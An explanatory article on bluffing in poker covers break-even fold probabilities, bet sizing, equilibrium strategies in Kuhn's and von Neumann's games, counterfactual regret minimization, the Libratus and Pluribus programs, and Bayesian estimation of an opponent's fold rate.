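# Predicting how an opponent will respond to a bluff: opponent models and risk-reward calculations in AI systems

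## What is a bluff, and when does it pay?

A bluff is a bet, claim or threat that misrepresents a weak position as a strong one and gains only if the other side gives way. People also bluff in negotiations, but most of the theory concerns poker, where the rules fix what every outcome pays and researchers can measure results over many thousands of hands. Émile Borel wrote a chapter on poker in 1938, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern included one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A poker program, like a human player, must estimate how likely the opponent is to fold and weigh the money it could win against the money it could lose.

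Ferguson and Ferguson describe a hand of five-card stud in *The Endgame in Poker* in which little matters besides the bluff. In the last round of betting, each player has four cards face up and one face down. One player shows a 5, a 6, a 7 and an 8; her opponent shows a pair of kings, a 3 and a 2. If her hidden card is a 4 or a 9, she has a straight (five cards in sequence) and beats anything he can hold. With any other card, she loses to the kings. Suppose her hidden card is a jack, the players have already staked $100 between them, and he checks (declines to bet). She could check too and lose, but she bets $50 instead.

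The $100 is the pot. He can now fold, leaving her the pot without seeing the jack, or call by matching her $50. If he calls, they go to a showdown, where the remaining players reveal their cards and the better hand wins all the money. According to *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a program that learns to exploit weak players, a player can win a pot only by holding the best hand at showdown or by making everyone else fold. With a jack, she can win only if he folds.

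He can work out her range, which is all the hands she could hold given how she has acted, with their probabilities. Eight of the 44 cards not face up are 4s and 9s, so a straight makes up about 18% of her range if the earlier betting gives no clue. The betting usually does give a clue, and Ferguson and Ferguson remark that it would be surprising if both players arrived at the same estimate.

She needs a different number, the fold probability, which is the chance that he will fold to this bet. With it she can compute the bet's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. She gets the fold probability from an opponent model, which predicts what he will do in each situation or describes the beliefs and habits that lead him to do it. If the model is right, she can play a best response, the strategy that earns the most against his. Without a model, she can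 play an equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012), a paper on opponent modelling, calls this approach pessimistic because it assumes an optimal opponent, while real opponents have weaknesses that a player could exploit to win more.

Stricter definitions of a bluff exclude some bets made with a poor hand. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, set two conditions. The bettor's hand must be weaker than the average hand an observer would expect behind that bet, and the bet must have a higher expected value than the passive alternative, a check or a call. The first condition depends on what the observer believes, so a bet with a fair hand can be a bluff if everyone expects a great one. The second is more debatable because it excludes bad bluffs. For example,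 a player who bets the jack into an opponent who never folds would not be bluffing under this definition. Poker players do call that a bluff, so it seems better to use the word for any bet that meets the first condition and to treat the second as a test of whether the bluff pays.

### The break-even fold probability

Let P be the pot, B the bet and f the fold probability. A pure bluff has no chance at showdown, so there are two outcomes. With probability f the opponent folds and the bluffer gains P. With probability 1 − f he calls and she loses B. The expected value is therefore

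fP − (1 − f)B

and it comes to zero when f = B/(P + B). This is the break-even fold probability. For $50 into $100 it is one third: if the opponent folds 40% of the time the bluff earns $10 on average, and if he folds 25% of the time it loses $12.50. A half-pot bluff can thus fail more often than it works and still make money.

| Bet into a $100 pot | Break-even fold probability | Average result if the opponent folds half the time |
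|---|---|---|
| $50 (half the pot) | 1/3 | +$25 |
| $100 (the pot) | 1/2 | $0 |
| $200 (twice the pot) | 2/3 | −$50 |

Part of the $100 pot was once hers, and beginners often want to count that part as a loss. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson treat the pot as a sunk cost that belongs to neither player, as the calculation above does. In their endgame paper, they count each player's contribution to the pot as part of that player's loss. Each player has put in a dollars, a bluff of b dollars wins a or loses a + b, and a check with a losing card loses a. The bluff and the check have the same expected value when the opponent folds with probability b/(2a + b). This is the same fraction as before, because the pot is 2a.

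The same fraction also gives the rate at which the opponent has to call to keep a pure bluff from making a profit. Friedman's 1971 paper *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives this rate as K/(1 + K) for a raise of one unit into a pot of K. Players now call it the minimum defence frequency. It depends only on the sizes of the bet and the pot, so it can be a poor forecast of how often even a competent opponent will call. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, solved 100,000 small poker games in which they varied how strong each side's cards tended to be and allowed only a pot-sized bet. The equilibrium calling rate fell as the bettor's cards got stronger relative to the caller's, so even an opponent who makes no mistakes can fold more often than the break-even figure. A formula that took this advantage into account predicted the calling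 rate with about a sixth of the mean squared error of always predicting one half, the minimum defence frequency for a pot-sized bet.

A bluff's expected profit falls quickly as opponents are added, because all of them have to fold. If two players would each fold to a pot-sized bet 60% of the time, independently, both fold only 36% of the time. With $100 in the pot, a bluff that earns $20 on average against either player alone loses $28 on average against both.

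If another betting round remains after the opponent calls, the bluffer can bet again, and she repeats the calculation with the larger pot. Suppose she bets $100 into a $100 pot, the opponent calls, and she then bets $300 into the $300 pot. Each bet equals the pot, so each breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. If he does so at both stages, she wins $100 half the time, wins $200 (the original pot and his first call) a quarter of the time, and loses $400 a quarter of the time, for an average of zero. Ferguson and Ferguson show that in their model, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is to repeat the one-round solution at every stage.

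### When the hand might win anyway

Many bluffs are not quite hopeless. Let e be the chance of winning after a call. The pot then holds P + 2B, of which the bluffer has just paid B, so the expected value of the bet becomes

fP + (1 − f)[e(P + 2B) − B].

Suppose a player with cards still to come bets $100 into a $100 pot and will win one time in five if the opponent calls. Poker players call this a semi-bluff. When called, her share of the $300 pot is worth $60, so she loses $40 on average, compared with $100 for a pure bluff, and the bet breaks even if the opponent folds only 29% of the time. The value of e must be her chance of winning against the hands that would call, which are usually the better part of the opponent's range. Her chance against his whole range is normally higher, so using it would overstate the bet's value.

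The 29% threshold compares betting with giving up, but she would seldom give up if she didn't bet, since she could check. If checking lets her see the remaining cards for free and she wins one time in five, the check is worth $20, ignoring later betting. The bet must then be worth more than $20, which requires her opponent to fold more than about 43% of the time. In general, if checking is worth C, a pure bluff is better than checking when f exceeds (B + C)/(P + B).

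Two of the oldest poker models, Borel's and von Neumann's, differ in what happens when a player does not bet. In Borel's she must fold, while in von Neumann's she checks and the hands go to showdown. Both models deal each player a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Ferguson and Ferguson work out the opponent's equilibrium response to a pot-sized bet in each game. In Borel's he folds half the time, so a bluff is worth nothing, the same as folding. In von Neumann's he folds five times in nine, so a bluff is worth a ninth of the pot. Checking is worth the same amount with the best hand she would bluff with.

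This is why good players bluff with their worst hands. A terrible hand and a merely poor one both lose if the opponent calls, but the poor one can still win if the player checks instead of bluffing. In a $100 pot, a hand that would win 30% of showdowns after a check is worth $30 on average. A pot-sized bluff gives up that $30, so it needs folds 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the jack. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives a language model written poker guidance in place of training, includes an instruction to bluff on the last round only with hands that lose at showdown.

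### How much to bet

A bigger bet costs the opponent more to call, so he will often fold more hands to it, but the bluffer loses more when he doesn't fold. To choose between bet sizes, she needs to know how the fold probability f changes with the bet B, rather than a single value of f. She should pick the size that maximizes f(B)P − (1 − f(B))B, where P is the pot before she bets.

The best bet size depends heavily on the opponent. Against someone who folds half the time whatever the bet size, the last column of the table shows that a small bet is best. Against someone who folds 30% of the time to a bet of half the pot, 60% to the full pot and 70% to twice the pot, the three bluffs are worth −$5, +$20 and +$10. The biggest bet wins the pot most often, but the pot-sized bet earns more on average. The fold rate f also doesn't have to rise with the bet size B. Some players bluff with about a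 tenth of the pot, hoping the opponent will think they have a strong hand and want a call. Such a bet needs to work only one time in eleven to break even.

*Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) gives a formula for a perfect opponent's f(B) in a version of von Neumann's game where the bettor may choose any size after seeing her hand. Facing a bet of s times the pot, the opponent folds with probability 1 − 6/(7(s + 1)), which is about 43% at half the pot, 57% at the pot and 71% at twice the pot. Each of these is slightly above the break-even figure, and every bluff, whatever its size, is worth one seventh of the pot. The bluffer therefore gains nothing by choosing one size over another against a perfect opponent. If one size does better than the others, her opponent is making a mistake in how he responds to bets.

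In the two games, how often the opponent folds to a bet depends partly on what other bets the bettor could have made. A pot-sized bet gets folds 5/9 of the time when it is the only bet the rules allow and 4/7 of the time when any size is allowed, a difference of less than two percentage points. An estimate of f(B) made under one set of betting rules may therefore not hold under another, even if the players are the same.

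The size of a bet can also reveal a bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that, in the stud hand, it is dangerous to let the amount depend on whether the hidden card is a winner. If a player bets $100 with her straights and $50 with her jacks, each amount may be right for that hand considered alone, but an opponent who notices the pattern will call every $50 bet.

### Uncertainty about the fold probability

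So far f has been a known number, but in practice the bluffer has only an estimate, which may be poor. Suppose she is considering a pot-sized bluff of $100 and thinks the opponent is equally likely to be timid, folding 75% of the time, or stubborn, folding 35%. The bluff is worth +$50 against the timid player and −$30 against the stubborn one, an average of +$10. It would be worth the same if she knew that he folds 55% of the time, the average of the two rates. Because the expected value is linear in f, a player who is making one decision and cares only about the average result needs only the mean of f. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) states the general theorem that the payoff against the mean of a distribution over opponent strategies equals the payoff against the whole distribution.

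For a single bluff, the mean of f, the probability that the opponent folds, is enough even if the player is risk-averse. A risk-averse player may prefer a sure sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff. She feels the loss of her bet more than the gain of the pot, so she needs the opponent to fold more often. But she still faces only two outcomes, which she weights by f and 1 − f, so she doesn't need to know more about f than its mean.

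A bluff can need to succeed more often in a tournament, where prizes depend on order of finish and doubling one's chips does not double one's expected prize money. Gilbert (2009) shows in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* that, under the standard formula for converting chips into prize money, a fair bet against one other player always lowers a player's expected winnings. The formula sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to her share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for each lower place. For example, three players might be competing for prizes of 50%, 30% and 20% of the money. Two have 1,000 chips each and are contesting a pot of 1,000, while the third has 1,500. One of the two considers betting all her chips on a pure bluff. Under the formula, she can expect 36.8% of the prize money if her opponent folds, 20% if he calls and knocks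 her out, and 29.6% if she checks and loses the pot. Because the bet equals the pot, the bluff would break even in chips if he folded 50% of the time, but to break even in prize money it needs him to fold 57% of the time.

The spread of the estimate begins to matter when a player makes several bluffs based on it. If the player in the earlier example makes ten pot-sized bluffs against the same man, her average total is +$100 whether she knows that he folds 55% of the time or thinks 75% and 35% are equally likely. The typical swing around that average (the standard deviation) is about $315 in the first case and about $490 in the second, because whichever folding rate is correct applies to all ten bluffs. The larger swing is a concern for a player with a limited bankroll.

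Repeated play also helps her, because she can learn how often the opponent folds. If he folds either 70% or 20% of the time, again with equal odds, the mean is 45% and a single pot-sized bluff loses $10 on average. But she could try one bluff and continue only if he folds. A fold would raise her estimate of his folding rate to 59%, making each further bluff worth almost $18. She sees that first fold 45% of the time, so each later opportunity to bluff adds $8 to the expected value of the first, and two are enough to recover the $10. If she already knew that he folded 45% of the time, she would have nothing to learn and the first bluff would be a mistake. *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on the bluffing card game Coup, makes the same distinction between an exploitative rule, which always takes the action that looks best on current estimates, and an exploratory one, which sometimes takes an action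 of uncertain value to improve those estimates.

All this assumes that f stays fixed while she studies it, but f will change if her opponent is learning too. *CoupVisor* puts more weight on the opponent's learning than on the gain in information, because an adversary can infer a player's fixed rule and exploit it. Each time the opponent calls and sees a worthless hand, he has reason to call more often, so a bluff's expected value has to include its effect on later bluffs. Estimating f from past hands, and deciding how far to trust the estimate, are larger problems that build on this one.

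### The caller's side

The opponent with the pair of kings has his own sum to do. His hand beats every bluff and loses to every straight, so only the chance that she is bluffing matters; call it q. If he calls the bet B he wins P + B with probability q and loses B otherwise. Calling is better than folding when q(P + B) exceeds (1 − q)B, that is, when

q > B/(P + 2B).

In an example from Ganzfried and Chiswick, a player bets $10 into a $30 pot. The caller risks $10 to win $40, so he should call if he expects to win more than 20% of the time. A chart in the poker magazine Card Player lists this threshold as 25% for a bet of half the pot, 33% for a bet the size of the pot and 40% for a bet of twice the pot. Larger bets tend to get more folds because the caller must think a bluff is more likely before a call is worth it.

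This fraction is easy to confuse with the bluffer's. B/(P + B) is how often the opponent must fold for a pure bluff to break even, while B/(P + 2B) is how likely a bluff must be for a call to break even. *PokerSkill*'s written guidance gives bet/(pot + bet) as the part of the range that should be bluffs. That is the right ratio of bluffs to strong bets, but it is too high as a share of all bets. A player who followed it literally would be bluffing with half of their pot-sized bets, and an opponent who called every one of those bets would gain half the pot on average.

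In the stud hand the bet was $50 into $100, so the threshold is 25%. Suppose all 44 unseen cards are equally likely and she always bets with the eight that make a straight. If she also bets with two of the 36 losing cards, a fifth of her bets are bluffs and he should always fold. If she bets with three of them, the share is 27% and he should always call. His best response therefore depends on a single card in her bluffing range, which he can't see. Equilibrium theory addresses how many bluffs she should include when she knows nothing about him. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution, he folds every time if she is so likely to hold the winner that bluffs would stay under the threshold even if she bet every card. For a pot-sized bet, that happens once her chance of having a winning card reaches two thirds.

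So the number the bluffer wants to predict depends on the opponent's beliefs about her, which her past play has helped to form. *The poker machine* (Harford, 2006) describes how, in the final of the 1972 World Series of Poker, Amarillo Slim had bluffed so often that when he bet all his chips with a full house, a very strong hand, his opponent took it for another bluff, called and lost. If Slim had held nothing, he would have lost all his chips to the same call.

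## How often should one bluff an opponent one knows nothing about?

In the stud hand, where eight of the possible hidden cards give the bettor a straight, the equilibrium number of losing cards to bluff with is two and two thirds. She bets with two particular losing cards every time and with one other losing card two-thirds of the time. A quarter of her bets are then bluffs, and her opponent averages the same whether he calls or folds. She can play this way without knowing how he usually plays.

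Ferguson and Ferguson call the reasoning behind this the indifference principle. When an opponent's equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, a player should choose her own frequencies so that both actions earn him the same. If she bluffed less, he would do better to fold every time, and she would then profit from bluffing with everything. If she bluffed more, he would call every time, and she would do better to stop bluffing. He likewise calls a half-pot bet two thirds of the time so that a bluff earns her no more than giving up. Her bluffing rate depends on how often she holds the winning hand, since more winning hands can support more bluffs, but his calling rate stays the same unless she holds the winner so often that he should always fold.

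A mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities. In 1928 von Neumann proved that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, each side has a strategy, usually a mixed one, that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. The two guarantees are the same amount, called the value of the game. Siegfried (2006), in *A Beautiful Math*, illustrates the theorem with a simple poker game. Two players each put in $5 and get one card, and black beats red. The first player can check or bet $3. In equilibrium she bluffs with three fifths of her red cards, her opponent calls with two fifths of his red cards, and she averages 30 cents a hand. Her bluffing rate is high for such a small bet because an opponent who calls a bluff with a red card only splits the pot, so she has to bluff more often before calling is worth as much to him as folding.

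Ferguson and Ferguson set out the solution to the random-number game from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. With a pot-sized bet, the first player bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks with the rest. The low hands are bluffs and make up a third of her bets, the share that leaves an opponent with a middling hand indifferent between calling and folding. She doesn't need to randomize her decisions, because her randomly dealt hand determines whether she bluffs. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this depends on the rules allowing only one bet size. If she can choose among many sizes, von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists, and in Norman's replacement she uses mixed strategies to bluff with low hands.

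### Kuhn's three-card game

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced the deck to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and worked out every equilibrium strategy for both players. Each player puts one unit into the pot and draws a card. The first player checks or bets one unit. If she bets, the second player calls or folds. If she checks, he can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet one unit. If he bets, she calls or folds. Nobody can raise. Even so, she has 27 complete plans of play and he has 64.

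Ordinary poker sense rules out most of these. Nobody should call with a 1, which always loses a showdown, or fold a 3, which always wins one. Betting with a 2 gains nothing, since an opponent with a 1 will fold and an opponent with a 3 will call. The first player still has to decide how often to bet with a 1, how often to bet with a 3, and how often to call with a 2 after checking. The second player has to decide how often to bluff with a 1 after the first player checks, and how often to call a bet with a 2.

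In equilibrium he does each of these one third of the time. The calling rate follows from her decision with a 1. If she checks, she loses her one unit whatever he does. If she bets, half the time he has a 3, calls, and wins two units from her. Otherwise he has a 2, which he calls with at some rate c, so she loses two units with probability c and wins one with probability 1 − c. The bluff is worth

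½(−2) + ½[(1 − c) − 2c] = −½ − 3c/2

and this equals −1, the result of checking, when c = 1/3. The break-even fold probability leads to the same answer. A bet of one unit into a pot of two needs folds a third of the time, and he has a 2 half the time and folds two thirds of those.

He sets his bluffing rate so that she gains nothing by calling more or less often when she has checked a 2 and he bets. He bets with every 3, so if he also bets with a third of his 1s, a quarter of his bets are bluffs, which is the break-even point for calling a half-pot bet.

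The second player has no other equilibrium strategy, but the first player has a family of them. She can bet her 3s with any probability g from 0 to 1, as long as she bets her 1s with probability g/3 and calls with her 2s with probability 1/3 + g/3. A quarter of her bets are again bluffs. The more often she bets her 3s, the fewer she has left when she checks, so she must call more often with her 2s to keep him from profiting by bluffing every time.

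The first player can choose g freely because a 3 earns her the same whether she bets or checks. An opponent holding a 2 calls her bet a third of the time, and an opponent holding a 1 bluffs a third of the time if she checks. Either response earns her one extra unit. Kuhn calls checking with a 3 "underbidding", and at one end of the family of equilibria she always underbids and never bluffs. The second player bluffs in every equilibrium. The first player's average results at that end of the family are as follows.

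| Her card, his card | What happens | Her average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Both check | −1 |
| 1, 3 | He bets and she folds | −1 |
| 2, 1 | He bets a third of the time; she calls a third of those bets | +2/3 |
| 2, 3 | He bets; she calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| 3, 1 | He bets a third of the time and she calls | +4/3 |
| 3, 2 | Both check | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and the results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average. Every other strategy in the family gives the same result. Kuhn thought her disadvantage plausibly came from having to take the initiative. In von Neumann's game, where only the first player can bet, she has the advantage.

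Kuhn also varied the size of the bet and found that the first player's strategy changes abruptly. If the bet is smaller than the ante (the unit each player puts in at the start), she always bets her 3s and must bluff with some of her 1s. If the bet is between one and two times the ante, she checks every hand, so she never bluffs. At exactly twice the ante, there is an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs, and the game is even. The family of strategies exists only because Kuhn's original bet equals the ante. A bluffing frequency that is right for one game can therefore be quite wrong for another with nearly the same rules.

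### A game with one bet

A simpler game separates the bluff from these other decisions. The pot holds $100. One player gets either a certain winner or a worthless hand, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet $100, after which her opponent calls or folds. Ferguson and Ferguson call the general model Basic Endgame.

If she never bet, she would win the pot half the time and average $50. In equilibrium she bets every winning hand and half of her worthless ones. A third of her bets are then bluffs, which is the fraction at which calling a pot-sized bet breaks even, so her opponent does equally well by calling or folding. He calls half the time, which makes her bluffs break even. A winning hand earns her $100 when he folds and $200 when he calls, for an average of $150. A worthless hand averages nothing whether she bluffs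 or checks. Over both kinds of hand she averages $75.

All of the extra $25 comes from her winning hands, because he has to call half of her bets in case she is bluffing.

She also averages $75 against opponents who don't play the equilibrium. Let c be the rate at which he calls. Half the time she has a winner, which is worth 100 + 100c. A quarter of the time she bluffs, and the bluff is worth 100(1 − c) − 100c, or 100 − 200c. The remaining quarter of the time she checks and gets nothing. Her average is

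½(100 + 100c) + ¼(100 − 200c) = 50 + 50c + 25 − 50c = 75.

Her average doesn't depend on how often he calls. If he always calls, she earns more from her winning hands but loses every bluff, and the two effects are equal in size. If he never calls, she collects only the pot with her winning hands but also wins it with every bluff. He has a guarantee too: if he calls half the time, she can't average more than $75 however often she bluffs.

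If there is a second round of betting, she bluffs much more in the first. Suppose she has the winner only one time in three and can bet $100 into the $100 pot, then $300 into the $300 pot if he calls. Out of every twelve hands, she has four winners and eight worthless ones. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution, she makes the first bet with all four winners and five of the worthless hands, and the second with the four winners and two of those five. More than half of her first bets are therefore bluffs, but her opponent can't just call them all, because a call often leaves him facing a larger bet in the second round. She averages $75, compared with $50 if only the first bet is allowed and $33 if there is no betting. Her chance of having a winner affects how often she starts a bluff, but after he calls, she continues with two fifths of her bluffs whatever that chance was.

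### Counterfactual regret minimization

Real poker games are too large to solve with a few indifference equations. A game's size can be measured by its number of information set​s. An information set is a decision as the player sees it, with her own cards and the betting so far but not the opponent's cards. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, while heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes in which players combine two private cards with five shared ones, has more than 10^14.

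*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which finds approximate equilibria by having a program play against itself. The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than the strategy the program was using. CFR usually turns regrets into a strategy by regret matching, in which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) credits this rule to Hart and Mas-Colell in 2000. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library for research on games, describes the CFR procedure as follows.

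1. At every information set, give each available action the same probability.
2. Work out each action's counterfactual value. This is its payoff against every hand the opponent might hold, weighted by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this point. The weighting leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the program can still evaluate situations that its current strategy avoids.
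3. Subtract the value of the current strategy from the value of each action, and add the difference to a running total for that action.
4. Set new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, or equal ones if no total is positive. Go back to step 2.
5. After many rounds, average the strategies from all of them. This average, and not the last strategy, is the program's answer.

In the one-bet game, bluffing appears within a few rounds, even though it isn't written into any of these steps. The table shows the bettor's bluffing rate and her opponent's calling rate when both players update at the same time.

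| Round | Worthless hands she bets | Bets he calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 67% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

In the first round she also bets only half of her winners, so half of her bets are bluffs and calling is profitable. From the second round she bets every winner and he calls every bet. Each bluff then loses $100, and the total for bluffing falls below zero, so she stops. Every bet he calls is now a winner, and his regret for not folding builds up until he folds every time. While he folds, each bluff would gain $100. Leaving out a constant factor for the chance of each deal, the total for bluffing rises from −100 after round 4 to +100 after round 6, while the total for checking stays at +50, so in round 7 she bluffs with two thirds of her worthless hands.

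He soon has reason to call again, and by round 11 he is calling 45% of the time. Each player keeps adjusting to the other, but their average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which she bluffs with half of her worthless hands and he calls half of her bets.

*Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) gives the two theorems behind this. If regret matching runs at every information set, a player's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's regret per round exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their average strategy. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error bound, although CFR usually converges faster than the bound guarantees.

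Averaging alone is not enough to find an equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares CFR on Kuhn poker with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past behaviour. It compares their exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to an opponent who responds perfectly than equilibrium play would. Fictitious play's exploitability stuck at about 0.33 units and had not fallen below 0.01 after 2,000 rounds. The survey links the difference to CFR's weighting of each situation by the chance of reaching it. CFR's average strategy also moved along Kuhn's family of equilibria as it ran. The first player's bluffing rate in these equilibria can be anywhere from zero to one third, so the rate CFR produces is not the only correct one.

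The method extends easily to games with more hands. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) applies CFR to von Neumann's game with 100 possible hands, keeping separate regret totals for each hand. The program may bluff with a hand in one round and check with it in the next, depending only on which choice would have earned more so far. By 2015 the program Cepheus had used a faster variant, CFR+, to solve heads-up limit hold'em for practical purposes. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors.

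### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, is many orders of magnitude larger. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of the two-player version against four professionals who specialized in it. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (147 mbb/hand), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A margin that large over so many hands is very unlikely to be luck.

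Libratus started from a blueprint, a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* reports that the blueprints for both Libratus and its successor were produced by variants of Monte Carlo CFR, which samples parts of the game on each iteration instead of going through all of it. Brown, Lerer and colleagues report in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that every top poker program of the previous seven years had used CFR. During play, Libratus solved the later part of each hand again in finer detail.

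In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em. In the main test it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, after a statistical correction for some of the luck. The evidence that Pluribus was the better player is therefore weaker than for Libratus, though still fairly good. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

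Both programs predicted their opponents in one sense. To decide whether to call a bet, a program needs the opponent's range, and it can calculate one by working out which hands an equilibrium player would have played the way the opponent did. In the one-bet game, the caller assumes that a third of the bets are bluffs because that is how a good bettor would play. He still assumes this on the thousandth hand, even if the bettor has had the winning hand every time he has called. A range calculated like this can be badly wrong about a real person, but the equilibrium guarantee holds whether or not the prediction is right.

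Libratus used records of its opponents' play to repair gaps in its own strategy, not to estimate how often a particular professional folded to a bluff. Each night it calculated equilibrium responses to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most often and that its blueprint covered poorly. When Pluribus searched ahead, it allowed for the other players switching to styles that folded, called or raised more than the blueprint, but it used the same set of styles for every opponent.

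### Limits of the equilibrium guarantee

Von Neumann's theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. In these games, any equilibrium strategy for one side works against any equilibrium strategy for the other, so Kuhn's first player can choose any bluffing rate in the family and still lose no more than 1/18 on average. With three players, each can follow a strategy from a different equilibrium, and the combination may not be an equilibrium. One player can also affect how the other two fare against each other. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other at no cost to himself, while all three remain in equilibrium. Nash and Shapley found in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* that their game had a well-defined value for some ratios of ante to bet but not for others.

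Pluribus therefore won without the kind of theoretical guarantee that a two-player program has. Its results show that the method worked against those professionals under those rules, and they are good practical evidence for using it at a full table. They don't rule out losses to opponents who play differently or cooperate against it. The theorem also doesn't cover most negotiations, because both sides can lose if a bluff prevents an agreement.

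Even with two players, an equilibrium strategy gains only part of what could be won from an opponent's mistakes. Against the second player's equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, a first player who bets with a 2 loses an average of half a unit with that card, while checking would lose her a third of a unit. The second player gains from this error without having to notice it. But if she bluffs with every 1, far more often than her equilibrium strategy allows, she loses no more on average than if she had bluffed at an equilibrium rate. To take advantage of this, he would have to call more often than his equilibrium strategy does.

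Errors in how often to bluff or call go unpunished in this way more often than other errors. In von Neumann's game with a pot-sized bet, a second player who calls with every hand above 1/9 calls eight times in nine, while one who calls only with hands above 7/9 calls twice in nine. Both do as well against the first player's equilibrium strategy as a perfect opponent would.

Some equilibrium strategies win more from an opponent's mistakes than others. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that in Borel's game, where a player who doesn't bet must fold, the first player can bluff with any of her weak hands and do equally well against an opponent who makes no mistakes, provided she bluffs the right amount in total. They recommend bluffing with the best of the weak hands, which will sometimes beat an opponent who calls with hands he should fold.

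The one-bet game offers no such choice. Against an opponent who calls every bet, a player who never bluffed would average $100. The equilibrium player averages $75 because she keeps bluffing with half of her worthless hands, however long they play, and he calls every time.

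## How can a program learn how a particular opponent responds?

The simplest opponent model is a count of how often the opponent folds to a certain bet. If he always calls, the program can stop bluffing him.

Suppose a player makes a pure bluff of $75 into a $100 pot. If her opponent folds with probability f, the bluff is worth 175f − 75 dollars, so it breaks even when f is 75/175, or about 43%. He has folded three of the ten times he has faced this bet, a raw fold rate of 30%, but raw rates are unreliable in small samples. After the first bet, his would have been either 0% or 100%.

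Bayesian estimation avoids these extremes by starting from a prior, a distribution describing her beliefs before she saw him play. The usual prior for a single probability is a Beta distribution. A Beta(2, 2) prior has a mean of 50% and works like four imaginary observations, two folds and two calls. She updates it by adding the real observations to the imaginary ones. With three folds in ten bets, the mean becomes (2 + 3)/(4 + 10), or 36%, and the next bluff loses $12.50 on average. If he had folded six times in ten, the mean would be 57% and the bluff would gain $25 on average.

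For a single bluff, only the mean of her estimate of his fold rate matters, so she should bet in the second case. She could still be wrong about him, because given this prior and six folds in ten, there is about a one in seven chance that his true fold rate is below 43%.

### How many observations it takes

Suppose the opponent really folds 50% of the time, which makes each bluff worth $12.50. After n observations, the 95% margin of error on a fold rate near one half is about 0.98/√n. It shrinks to seven percentage points, the gap between 50% and the break-even rate of 43%, at about 200 observations. Even then, roughly half of such records would, by chance, be too close to break-even to show that the opponent folds often enough for bluffing to be profitable. An 80% chance of telling the two rates apart takes nearly 400 observations.

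All of those observations have to come from the same situation. If it arises once every 50 hands, 200 observations take 10,000 hands, but *Bayes' Bluff* considers matches against people that may last only two or three hundred. Large mistakes take far fewer observations to detect. By the same standard, about a dozen are enough to distinguish an opponent who folds 70% of the time from one who folds at the break-even rate. In a short match, a program that relies on counting is therefore likely to detect only an opponent's largest mistakes.

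A program can get more out of its data by pooling similar situations. Suppose the opponent has folded six times in ten to this $75 bet, and 80 times in 200 to last-round bets of all sizes. The program could use the wider record as its prior, counting its 40% fold rate as ten extra observations, four of them folds. The estimate is then (4 + 6)/20, or 50%, and the bluff is worth $12.50 on average. The more the opponent's fold rate varies with bet size, the less weight the wider record should get, because it is a poorer guide to this particular bet.

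### Hands that nobody sees

Folds and calls are public, so she can count them without seeing his cards. It is harder to learn which hands he folds. She needs to know this to predict how he will respond after different betting or with different shared cards, because his range will be different.

Suppose a player bets into an opponent whose range is 30% strong hands, 40% middling and 30% weak. He calls her bet with all of the strong hands, half of the middling ones and none of the weak ones, so he folds half the time. Over 100 bets she sees 50 of his hands at showdown, 30 strong and 20 middling. Strong hands are 60% of what she sees but only 30% of what he held. If she assumed the hands he showed represented his whole range, she would conclude that he is hardly worth bluffing. Those hands are still the right sample for estimating a semi-bluff's chance of winning after a call.

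The same problem affects her calls. If she folds to his bet, she doesn't find out whether he was bluffing. *Bayes' Bluff* describes this problem in Vexbot, an earlier program based on frequency counts. After an opponent showed several strong hands in a certain situation, Vexbot could estimate that he would always have the winning hand there, and it would then fold with high probability. When it folded, it didn't see the hands that would have corrected the estimate.

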